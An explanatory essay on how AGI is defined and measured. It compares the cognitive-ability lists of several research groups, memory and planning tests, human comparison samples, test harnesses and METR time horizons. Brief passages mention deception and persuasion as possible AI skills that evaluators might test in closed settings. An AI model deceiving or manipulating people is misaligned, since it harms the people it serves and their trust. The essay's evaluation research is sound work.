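Forgetting is worth requiring because a test of recall alone would not detect some memory problems. For example, an assistant might keep both a client's old and new addresses and sometimes use the old one.

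Burnell and colleagues distinguish memory from learning by how each can fail. A system fails at learning if it recalls old facts but can't update them, and at memory if it learns a fact but later loses it. Evaluators should measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. Burnell and colleagues do not divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, because these are mechanisms of the human brain and may have no equivalent in a machine.

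Like Morris and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues aim to describe what a system can do, not how it does it. Their definition of reasoning fits poorly with that aim. They write that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, but pattern matching is a process, and a correct answer alone doesn't reveal which process produced it. Evaluators can only look for indirect signs, such as whether performance collapses on problems unlike those the system has seen.

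### Where the two lists disagree

The table matches the ten abilities of 2025 with the ten faculties of 2026.

| Ability in the 2025 definition | Closest match in the 2026 framework |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory (semantic memory) |
| Reading and writing | Perception (reading), generation (writing) |
| Mathematics | Reasoning, problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, problem solving, executive functions (planning), social cognition (theory of mind) |
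| Working memory | Executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning, memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory |
| Visual processing | Perception |
| Auditory processing | Perception, generation (speech) |
| Speed | None; evaluators measure it separately |
| No separate ability | Attention |
| No separate ability | Metacognition |

The 2025 list counts mathematics and literacy as separate abilities, as CHC theory does. In their 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues treat mathematics as one use of reasoning and problem solving, and they place reading under perception and writing under generation. This difference affects how general a language model appears. GPT-5 received full marks in 2025 for both mathematics and literacy, which made up a fifth of the list. Under the 2026 framework, the same strengths would count toward only parts of several faculties.

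The 2026 framework also includes text perception, an ability with no direct human equivalent. People read with their eyes or fingers, whereas a language model receives text as numerical codes for words and pieces of words. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

Hendrycks and colleagues make speed one of their ten abilities, and include reaction time, reading speed and control of a mouse pointer. Burnell and colleagues regard speed as only partly cognitive, because it also depends on the hardware and the network. They recommend measuring it for every faculty and reporting it separately. Their position seems better suited to machines, because a company could raise a model's speed scores by running it on faster chips, without changing anything the model had learned. Speed still matters, since a self-driving car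 that recognizes a hazard too late is unsafe.

Both groups require learning, but they classify it differently. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ability to keep learning new information under long-term memory storage. Burnell and colleagues separate acquiring information from retaining it and list six kinds of learning, including learning by watching others and learning from reward and punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat the memory quiz with the invented stories mainly as a test of working memory, whereas Burnell and colleagues could count it as a test of memory over a short time.

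The 2025 definition includes attention only as part of other abilities, such as working memory and searching a picture. Its closest requirement to metacognition is avoiding hallucinations, or invented facts. That does not cover everything Morris and colleagues wanted, because a system could avoid inventing facts and still misjudge whether it can finish a task.

Hendrycks and colleagues similarly divide social ability among other categories, with empathy under commonsense knowledge, recognition of facial emotions under image captioning and theory of mind under reasoning. Burnell and colleagues make social cognition a separate category and add cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception, though they note that the last two could be harmful. An inability to negotiate would count against a system in the 2026 framework but not under the 2025 definition.

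These choices influence which tests people build. When Burnell and colleagues announced their framework, they said evaluations were most lacking for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these faculties. Of the five, only learning closely matches a single ability on the 2025 list.

The frameworks also differ on movement and creativity. Morris and colleagues do not require physical tasks, but the 2026 framework lists control of a body or robot among the abilities under generation. Morris and colleagues say a benchmark should measure creativity, among other properties. Burnell and colleagues do not treat it as a separate faculty because judgments of quality are subjective, but they cover some of its ingredients under cognitive flexibility and knowledge.

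### Does a human list fit a machine?

The main objection to both lists is that abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. An adult with a large vocabulary usually has good general knowledge, so psychologists can learn a lot from a short test. Researchers can't assume the same of a language model, because its training may have covered the test material thoroughly but neglected something that people normally learn alongside it.

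Psychologists disagree about the structure of cognitive abilities even in people. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but also refer readers to a 2019 critique by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom. Critics have objected that the theory explains little and makes few testable predictions, and that independent researchers do not consistently reproduce its factor structure.

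Critics also call the evidence for the theory circular, because test makers designed the Woodcock-Johnson intelligence tests around it and then used the results to confirm it. McGrew accepts that this was a fair criticism in the early years but considers it settled. He cites an analysis of six test batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the CHC classification of 65 of 66 tests. This is better evidence than results from a single battery, but it is not fully independent because almost all major intelligence tests came to follow CHC designs, as Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out.

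Factor analysis also assumes that hidden abilities lie behind the scores. McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023) discuss two alternatives to a general ability in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*. In process overlap theory, tests correlate because they draw on some of the same mental processes. In mutualism, abilities strengthen one another as a person develops, as when a larger vocabulary makes reading easier and reading then adds to the vocabulary. Either theory could explain the correlations in the four-test example.

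Researchers have applied the same statistics to language models, treating each model as a test-taker. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence that the models could solve new problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

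The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), in which one component accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. The usual figure for people is 40% to 60%, and in the example of four tests it would be 62.5%. Taken at face value, these results suggest that abilities are more closely correlated in language models than in people, which would make a list of ten separate abilities less useful.

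A simpler explanation for the correlation between benchmark scores is that models differ in size and release date. Similarly, if a psychologist tested children aged 5 to 15 and ignored their ages, reading, arithmetic and even running speed would all correlate, because older children are better at all three. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. He built a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with allowance for measurement error. The dominant factor then disappeared, and his model predicted scores on benchmarks not used to fit it better than an existing method based on size and performance.

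Krakauer gives further reasons for caution. Developers train models on overlapping collections of internet text, build on earlier models and know which benchmarks people will use. None of this has an equivalent in a random sample of adults. He also divided the models by release date and analysed four benchmarks within each period, which reduces the effect of general progress over time. The first component's share of the variation fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, when models trained for longer reasoning appeared. Models may have begun to specialize, but the last group had only four models, and with four models the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are unrelated. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor.

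The choice of benchmarks also limits the finding. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover academic knowledge, mathematics, science questions and code, all in text. None tests whether a model remembers last week's conversation or understands a piece of music. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, so a wider set of tests might well show less evidence of a single ability. The studies therefore do not establish that machines have one general ability, and they don't support the ten human abilities either.

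Morris and colleagues warn that tests from psychology may not be valid for machines and that researchers must check this first. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to AI, and they expect machines to develop abilities not on their list. Some machines already perceive through LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Hendrycks and colleagues call their list incomplete, and their examples are specific to English.

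Their main reply is that humans are, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, "the only existing example of general intelligence". This is a good reason to use human abilities as a list of requirements. If AGI means matching people, an AGI has to remember, plan and understand others, whether or not those abilities form separate groups inside the machine. But the reply does not justify inferring good general memory from success on a few memory tasks. That inference relies on correlations found in people, which researchers would have to establish again for machines.

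Burnell and colleagues describe their list of faculties as a starting point, and future versions could drop some or add others. They have good theoretical reasons to expect, for instance, that a system that can't plan will struggle with long projects, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate such links. If systems that failed the planning tests regularly completed long projects, either the tests would be poor measures of planning or planning as people do it would matter less for machines.

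## Turning an ability into tasks

To test planning, researchers must first turn it into tasks a system can attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues do this with task specifications, which describe what a system must be able to do and which many different test sets could sample. For planning, the system must work out a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. They then name two datasets, Natural Plan and the block-stacking problems in PlanBench, and require a system to score at least 90% on each to earn the one point for planning in the AGI Score.

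### Solving a dataset and solving a task

A system solves a dataset by scoring above a threshold on its items, and solves the task if it can also handle items nobody has written yet. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat solving the dataset as necessary but not sufficient for solving the task. For example, a system that scores 70% on Natural Plan does not earn the point for planning, and one that scores 95% must still show that it can plan in other settings.

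One of their sample questions for theory of mind shows why a correct answer needs checking. A can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Is she likely to know about the mould? She isn't, but a system that met many such puzzles in training could have learned just that the person in the story never knows. An evaluator could test for this by replacing the can with a glass jar, so that Mary can see the mould. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend checks of this general kind, such as rephrasing a question or asking a similar one, because companies sometimes train their models on material very close to the tests.

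The appendix by Hendrycks and colleagues is often more lenient than their general rule. More than 95% on GSM8K is enough for both arithmetic points, and 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic puzzles, is enough for both deduction points, though these scores are "subject to memorization and robustness checks". To run those checks, the evaluator must again go beyond the dataset, and must decide how many rephrased questions to ask and how large a drop in accuracy to tolerate.

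An evaluator can replace a dataset that is no longer useful and still test the same ability, but the switch might account for part of any change in the score.

### Long-term memory storage, from description to pass mark

Hendrycks and colleagues name no dataset for some abilities, such as long-term memory storage, so evaluators have to write the items themselves. To meet the specification, a system must take in new information from recent experience and keep it. Storage carries ten points: four for associative memory, which links unrelated things such as a face and a name; three for remembering the gist of stories, films and past conversations; and three for reproducing something exactly.

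Set recall is one of the exact-reproduction tests and is worth one point. The evaluator shows the system 10 to 20 words, and after "48 hours' worth of experiences", the system has to name them in any order. To pass, it needs at least 90% recall (the share of the original words that it named) and at least 90% precision (the share of the words it named that were on the list).

Suppose the list has 20 words. A system that names 18 of them and nothing else passes. If it also names three words that were not on the list, its recall is still 90%, but its precision drops to 18 out of 21, or about 86%, and it fails. Without the precision requirement, a system could pass by naming every common noun in English.

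In every test of memory storage, the questions must come in a new session, and external tools such as web search must be off. For text, the new session probably matters more than the delay. Forty-eight hours of nonstop speech at 150 words a minute comes to 432,000 words. A context window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) could hold all of that and the original list, so a language model could pass within one session by looking back. In a new session the window starts empty, so the model can answer only if the system kept something from the first session.

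A published dataset can contain the stories and questions, but it can't enforce the two-day delay between them. An evaluator who runs it in the usual way puts the story and the question into the same prompt, as in the memory quiz about the baker, and so tests working memory. Waiting and opening a new session fixes this, but if the stories are public, later models may have been trained on them. A valid test therefore needs new items and a fixed procedure for presenting them.

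GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on all three parts of memory storage. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described the same gap in February 2026, when he said that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", because they absorb knowledge before release and do not keep learning from experience (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026).

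### Capability contortions

The new-session rule guards against capability contortions, which are workarounds such as using a long context window in place of lasting memory. Processing so much text takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention. Hendrycks and colleagues also think such workarounds mislead people about when AGI will arrive.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that web search hides two weaknesses: a model can't reliably retrieve the facts it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences that it can update. They test retrieval with search switched off and require a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5 received none of the four points available for avoiding hallucinations.

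Morris and colleagues want to judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it. By that standard, a long context window would be an acceptable substitute for lasting memory if it let a system do everything that lasting memory lets a person do. People, too, use substitutes for memory when they keep diaries and look things up. The best argument against accepting the context window is that weeks of experience won't fit in it. An evaluator can show this by taking the window away, as the new-session rule does, or by lengthening the job until the window fails. Lengthening the job takes more time but assumes less about how a memory ought to work.

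Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of a mechanism, a module that keeps adjusting the model's internal weights as it gains experience. Burnell and colleagues avoid suggesting one and ask only how well the system keeps track of information over time. The difference would matter for a chatbot that saves notes in a file and reads them at the start of each session. Burnell and colleagues could score its memory like any other system's, but a grader using Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 definition would first have to decide whether the file is part of the system or an external tool.

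Tests can only partly isolate an ability. A system must be able to watch a film to pass the film-recall test, and to reproduce something like a circuit diagram to pass the design-recall test. A system with a perfect memory for text but no vision would lose points for memory storage when it should lose them only for vision. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that abilities depend on one another and that their tests often combine several. A zero for memory storage could therefore have more than one cause, and an evaluator has to look at the separate tests to find it.

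### Five requirements for a task

Burnell and colleagues set five requirements for the tasks in their framework. Each guards against a different way of misreading a score.

Tasks should target a specific ability. If a system fails to book a holiday, it's unclear whether it planned badly, forgot the dates or misread a web page. Tasks should also be held out, because a system that has already seen the answers, or a strategy for finding them, can pass without the ability. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results, because a company that writes, runs and grades its own test has an interest in the outcome. An audit is more important when the tasks are private, since outsiders can't check them for faults.

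The tasks should vary in how hard people find them. Some tasks that people find easy are hard for AI systems, and a test with only expert problems would leave them out. If a test had only easy problems, almost every adult would get full marks, so evaluators could not distinguish a system that matches the average person from one that matches the best.

Tasks should vary in structure and format too, such as multiple-choice and open answers, text and images, or single questions and problems with several steps. Quirks of format can raise or lower scores for people as well as machines. Burnell and colleagues cite 1985 work by Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak, who found that people solved a logic puzzle more easily when it resembled a familiar rule about permission. An evaluator who used only the familiar version would overestimate people's logical ability.

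Some tests in the 2025 definition meet these requirements better than others. For induction, Hendrycks and colleagues use two sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. They keep both sets private, which protects against contamination, and present each one as pictures and as verbal descriptions, which shows whether a system depends on one format. The sample items for memory storage are in the published paper, so they are no longer safe to use directly, but an evaluator can use them as models for new items.

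### The living benchmark

Morris and colleagues argue that even a set of tasks that meets these requirements will be incomplete, because nobody can list everything that a general intelligence could do. They conclude that a test for AGI should be a "living benchmark", with an agreed process for proposing and accepting new tasks. They expect it to include open-ended and interactive tasks that people have to judge, because these resemble real activities more closely than most automated tests do. They also think that many organizations and disciplines should help design it.

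The reason for this proposal is that it's easier to show that a system isn't an AGI at a given level than to show that it is. Testers can rule it out by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. But passing a finite list of tasks doesn't prove that a system is an AGI, since it might fail the next one. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest that, for practical purposes, people can treat a system as having a given level of generality if it passes most of the benchmark at that level, including new tasks that testers have added. Any remaining failures would be too specialized or unusual to matter much.

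Failing a single task may not rule a system out as a general intelligence. Morris and colleagues decline to set a pass mark but expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, because individual people also cannot do some ordinary tasks. If the mark were 95%, a system could fail one task in twenty and still qualify. A single failure would then rule it out only if every general intelligence must be able to do that task, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether any such tasks exist.

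The positive half depends on how testers choose the new tasks. If they drew 300 at random and the system passed them all, they could be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of such tasks. But there is no list of tasks to sample from, and testers are more likely to look for weak points. If skilled people search for months and find nothing, that is impressive evidence, but testers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

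Morris and colleagues also lean towards including potentially dangerous skills, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, because most of these have good uses too. They would run the tests in a closed environment. Publishing the tests could help malicious people train systems for those skills, so a living benchmark open to everyone's contributions might still have to keep some tasks private.

### Which tasks exist so far

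Useful tests already exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, according to Burnell and colleagues. Google DeepMind used Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, to hold a contest for the five faculties with the largest gaps in existing tests. According to Burnell and Kelly's announcement, entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to build a test and try it on a range of leading models. Prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries on each faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000. The organizers planned to announce the results on 1 June.

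*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, describes a planning test in which models assign employees to shifts. The entrant used optimization software to find the best possible schedule and scored each model's answer against it from 0 to 100. A program generates the problems, so evaluators can produce new ones if they suspect contamination. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 slots, and the mean score across all models fell from 81.5 on small schedules to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones.

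The models rank differently on large schedules than in the overall average. GPT-5.4 came second overall with 71.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth with 63.1. But on large schedules, Opus scored 47.6 and GPT-5.4 only 31.2, the lowest of the top four. Planning may not explain the difference, because a larger schedule also requires a much longer answer, and a model might lose track of what it has already written. Burnell and colleagues would want tests of planning in other formats before drawing a conclusion. They would also want scores from people, since the best possible schedule doesn't show how well people would do.

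There is little good evidence about the winning entries. An opinion piece, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, reports that a grand prize went to an entry called "blatant AI slop", based on the verdict of an unnamed community. The piece uses the story to make a wider point about trust in AI tools. Even if a model wrote the entry, the test could still be sound. Evaluators would have to check whether its items isolate the intended faculty and whether the answers are right.

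In November 2026 Google DeepMind released another benchmark on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam, whose name plays on Humanity's Last Exam. It has 544 prompts that test reliability (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). It is meant to check whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time and not just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A model with a 98% chance of answering a question correctly looks almost perfect if evaluators ask once, but it has only about an 82% chance of being right ten times in a row, assuming its errors are independent.

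Reliability isn't one of the ten faculties, so this benchmark does not directly fill any of the five gaps. The accompanying contest is closer to what Morris and colleagues had in mind, because it is an organized search for ordinary failures. It offers $50,000 over three weeks to people who find tasks that leading models still fail.

### When graders disagree

A specification that remains in use after its datasets are outdated requires more judgment from the grader. Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment was reasonable.

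Estimates for memory storage, for example, could differ between graders. Set recall has a pass mark of 90%, but story recall has none. The evaluator gives the system a new story of about 3,000 words and later asks about the plot, the characters' motives and the themes. If the system gets the plot right but misunderstands a motive, one grader might pass it and another might fail it. Similarly, it is unclear whether a system that remembers nine of a user's ten preferences would earn the point for following them consistently.

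The chatbot with the notes file could cause a larger disagreement. If its notes work perfectly for text, a grader who counts the file as part of the system could award six points, while one who counts it as an external tool would award none. The six points are one each for following a user's preferences, carrying out a learned procedure, recalling a story, recalling past conversations, repeating a short text and recalling a set of words. That difference is a fifth of the 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same scale.

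Examiners who mark essays face the same problem, and they reduce it with detailed marking guides and a second marker. Two graders could likewise score a system independently and publish both sets of marks with their reasons. Readers could then see how much of the total score depends on the grader, although the specification itself would be no more exact.

### Rating items by what they demand

Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. start with abilities and look for items to test them, while Zhou et al. (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start with items and work out which abilities each one requires. Zhou et al. wrote 18 rubrics that describe increasing levels of demand. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses the rubrics to choose smaller subsets of benchmark items, GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on each dimension, based on how much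 that ability contributes to solving it. The dimensions include logical reasoning, attention, social cognition and several kinds of knowledge.

A question about whether a 95-minute train journey starting at 14:20 will end before a shop closes at 16:00 might get a 2 for quantitative reasoning, a 1 for everyday knowledge and a 0 for natural science. Once every item has such ratings, an evaluator can see how a system's success rate changes with the level an item requires. If the system solves nearly all items at level 2 of quantitative reasoning, about half at level 3 and few at level 4, its ability on that scale is around 3.

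In an ordinary test, an item counts as hard when most test-takers get it wrong, so its difficulty depends on who takes the test. Zhou and colleagues designed their levels not to depend on any particular group of test-takers. They also intend the scales not to saturate. Once systems master the items at level 3, evaluators can look for items at levels 4 and 5 on the same scale.

The ratings can also help predict which items a system will fail, whereas a benchmark average of 80% shows only that it will fail one in five. Zhou and colleagues built an "assessor", a separate predictor that uses an item's demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess to estimate whether a system will get it right. They report high predictive power for unseen items, including items from new tasks and benchmarks. This matters for the gap between solving a dataset and solving a task, because an evaluator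 could use results on one set of items to forecast success on another and then check the forecast.

Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* tests such forecasts independently. From September to November 2026, teams submit code that predicts whether an AI system answered a given item correctly, and the organizers run it on recorded responses they have never released. They use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A 90% prediction scores 0.01 if the system was right and 0.81 if it was wrong, while always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The organizers calculate the score separately for each system, so bad forecasts for one remain visible even when the forecasts for others are good.

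Good predictions would show that the ratings capture something about what makes items hard, but not that a rating labelled "attention" measures attention. That rating could predict success for another reason, such as the item's length. The rater could also misjudge what is hard for a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues ask how many times the letter "r" appears in "raspberry", and GPT-4 failed their test of such questions because it had trouble with the individual letters inside words. A rater using a rubric written with human abilities in mind would presumably rate the question as easy, and the assessor would then expect the model to succeed.

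The method also depends on existing items. It can reveal that benchmarks contain more questions about social cognition than their titles suggest, which would help with one of the gaps that Burnell and colleagues identified. But none of the 16 dimensions in *Scales++* concerns keeping information from one session to the next, and rating single prompts could not add the missing two-day delay. The levels also do not refer to any population, so a system's level doesn't show how many people could solve the same items. Anyone who defines AGI as matching people still has to test people on those items.

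## Setting the human comparison and the test conditions

"Human level" could refer to a child, a typical adult or the best specialist in the world. Readers can check a claim that a system has reached it only if they know which group is meant. Each of the three frameworks uses a different group.

### Three groups of people

Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would judge a system's English writing only against adults who are literate and fluent in English. They use an unskilled person as the standard only at their lowest level, "Emerging".

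Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with a well-educated adult. An AGI Score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test. They don't mean simply someone with a college degree, or the combined knowledge of all educated people, which no individual has.

They set pass marks instead of testing a sample of such adults. In chemistry, for example, a system passes if it gets the top grade of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam, a college-level test for American secondary-school students. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a 5 often puts a student at about the 80th percentile of test-takers or higher. These test-takers are mostly teenagers who have just finished an advanced chemistry course, so many well-educated adults would probably fail. Other pass marks have no stated connection to human performance. A system needs more than 85% on PIQA, a test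 of physical common sense, but the specification includes no estimate of how many adults would reach that score.

Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States. They want the sample to capture the full range of human ability, but they limit it to adults with this education because they also want to know how well systems will do in real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire at school and as adults.

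Suppose a system solves 18 of the 40 problems on a programming test. Evaluators give the same test to 1,000 adults who represent the population that finished secondary school. Of these adults, 900 can't program, and all of them solve fewer than 18 problems. Of the 100 who can program, 40 solve fewer than 18. The system therefore outperforms 940 of the 1,000 adults, which puts it at the 94th percentile overall but at the 40th among the programmers. Burnell and colleagues would record a result far above the median, while Morris and colleagues would rate the system below "Competent" at programming.

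The choice of group matters much less for abilities that nearly everyone has. Almost any adult can follow a short story and remember who did what, so a group of adults with that skill is nearly the same as a representative sample of adults. The two standards differ on specialist tasks, where language models have also improved most visibly.

Comparing a system with skilled adults on every task also sets a standard that no person meets. The median programmer is usually a poor translator and knows little about nursing. A system that matched the median programmer, translator and nurse would have a wider range of skills than any of them. That standard suits a test of whether a system could do skilled work in many fields. The representative sample seems a better choice for judging whether a system matches a person. However, its education requirement is hard to justify as part of a definition of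 general intelligence, because an adult who left school at 14 also reasons, plans and learns. The requirement makes more sense as a practical decision about how much knowledge to expect.

### How many people to test

A system's percentile in a sample of people is an estimate of its percentile in the population. If evaluators test n randomly chosen people and a share p of them score below the system, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 300 people and a system at the sample median, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/300), or about 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about the 44th to the 56th percentile. Halving the standard error would take 1,200 people.

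The estimate is less precise if only some of the people in the sample have the skill. If one adult in ten can program, as in the example, a representative sample of 300 adults would include about 30 programmers. A system at the 40th percentile of those 30 could be anywhere from about the 22nd to the 58th percentile of all programmers. Evaluators who want the comparison that Morris and colleagues describe would have to recruit programmers separately.

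At the top of the scale, 300 people are too few for a different reason. The 99th-percentile score depends on just the three people in the top 1% of the sample. If one of them slept badly before the test, that score might drop by several points, while one tired person near the middle would hardly change the median. A random sample of 300 also has about a 5% chance of including nobody from the top 1% of the population.

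Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile to describe a system that can match almost anyone in the sample. They also consider a stricter test, in which the system must equal or beat the best score in the sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify. If a system beats all 300 people in the sample, evaluators can be about 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of the population would beat it. In a country with 200 million adults, that could still be almost two million people. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample will include the full range of human ability, and call for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from such a result.

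These calculations assume that the evaluators chose people at random and that everyone tried. If only people with free afternoons and fast laptops sign up, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise but won't make it representative. People who are paid the same whether they think or guess may guess, which lowers the human score and makes the system look better than it is.

The system's own score varies too. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can produce very different results when it repeats a task, particularly one with many steps. If the system in the programming example solved 18 problems in one run, 14 in the next and 22 in a third, its percentile among programmers would change considerably even if the human sample were perfect.

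### A model or a whole system

The people and the system also need comparable test conditions. Evaluators used to test a model on its own, but companies now deploy models with standing instructions, search engines, programs that run code, and sometimes other AI models. A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and context management. Changing the harness can change a score a great deal. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

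Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, so an outside evaluator may be unable to separate the model from the other parts. Testing the model alone also would not show how the system performs in use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also has modules with different functions, and nobody tests a person's intelligence with some of them removed.

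They concede that the intelligence one attributes to a model then depends on its harness, and compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use a product, because the product includes the harness. It matters more to anyone tracking progress in models, because a company could raise its score by ten points by improving only its search tool, without changing the model. Testing several models with the same harness makes it easier to attribute a difference to the models, though a harness may suit one model better than another.

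### When tools change what a test measures

Burnell and colleagues use memory for historical events as an example. If a system can search the internet during the test, the evaluators learn how well it searches but very little about what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to consider such problems separately for each test and, at a minimum, require that the people in the comparison get the same tools as the AI system.

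The rule makes the comparison fairer, but if both people and the model can search the internet, the history test still measures how well they search, not how well they remember. To compare memory, the evaluators have to take the internet away from both. Similarly, in the memory quiz with the invented stories, equal treatment would let people look back at the story, as the model can, and then neither would need to remember much.

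Hendrycks and colleagues decide separately for each test whether to allow tools. They turn search off for common-sense questions, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking a loaf of bread, and on for current affairs, such as who is president of the United States. This is reasonable because last month's election can't be in the training data of a model whose training ended a year ago, whereas a person would have heard about it. But a system can therefore earn the current-affairs point, unlike most of their general-knowledge points, by looking things up.

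Morris and colleagues leave open whether the comparison should allow tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a person whose car already has some driver assistance, rather than a person driving without any modern safety aids, because the assisted driver is the realistic alternative.

This example also shows that giving people the same tools is difficult when some tools contain AI. If a system can call on another language model during a test, the human participants would get that model too under this rule, and the "human" baseline would include an AI's work. Such a baseline is useful to an employer choosing between a person with AI and an AI alone, but it is less useful for deciding whether AI matches people, and it would rise every time the tool improved.

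### Measuring difficulty in human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure that compares systems with people using the time people need for a task instead of percentiles. A system's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. When AI systems succeed, they usually finish much faster than people.

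In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation begins with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. It then has the AI system attempt each task six times, and fits a curve to the results that predicts success from human time. One can write the curve as

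P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. If a system has a horizon of two hours and b is 1, the curve predicts an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

Real results are less smooth. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. An employer giving it a two-hour task would therefore usually want to know which of these groups the task belongs to.

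The horizon also depends on the people METR timed. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A programmer who already knew the code would often finish sooner, so a horizon based on that programmer's times would be shorter.

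A January 2026 note by one of the paper's main authors (METR, 2026) lists other choices behind the human times. If several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people who take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Across the tasks, ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. METR also leaves out failed attempts, because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task. If it treated a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that a task takes more than five hours, its estimates would rise. Longer human times would lengthen AI systems' measured horizons even if the systems had not improved.

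Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of people much like its own staff. The sample doesn't represent adults in general, but a representative sample would be useless here because most adults could not finish the tasks at any speed. The small number of people is a more serious problem. Few of the tasks have more than a handful of human times, and most of the longest have none, so METR uses estimates for them. METR's January note argues that this has little effect on the long-term trend, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000 and an error of 25% is tiny by comparison. The note accepts that a consistent error in the times for the longest tasks could distort the apparent speed of progress in 2025.

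Another objection is that requiring the same 50% success rate at every task length may be unfair, since people also fail more often as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing systems with people's own success rates instead. METR gives those rates little weight because the participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. The proposal would make the comparison with people more direct, but the result would then depend on how hard the participants tried.

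Difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with human time either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. They found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily with human time outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They recommend publishing each horizon with plots that show how well human time predicts success.

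Horizons also differ between kinds of work. According to METR's January note, horizons in its follow-up research were similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how long a task the same system could do in an office.

### Counting cheating

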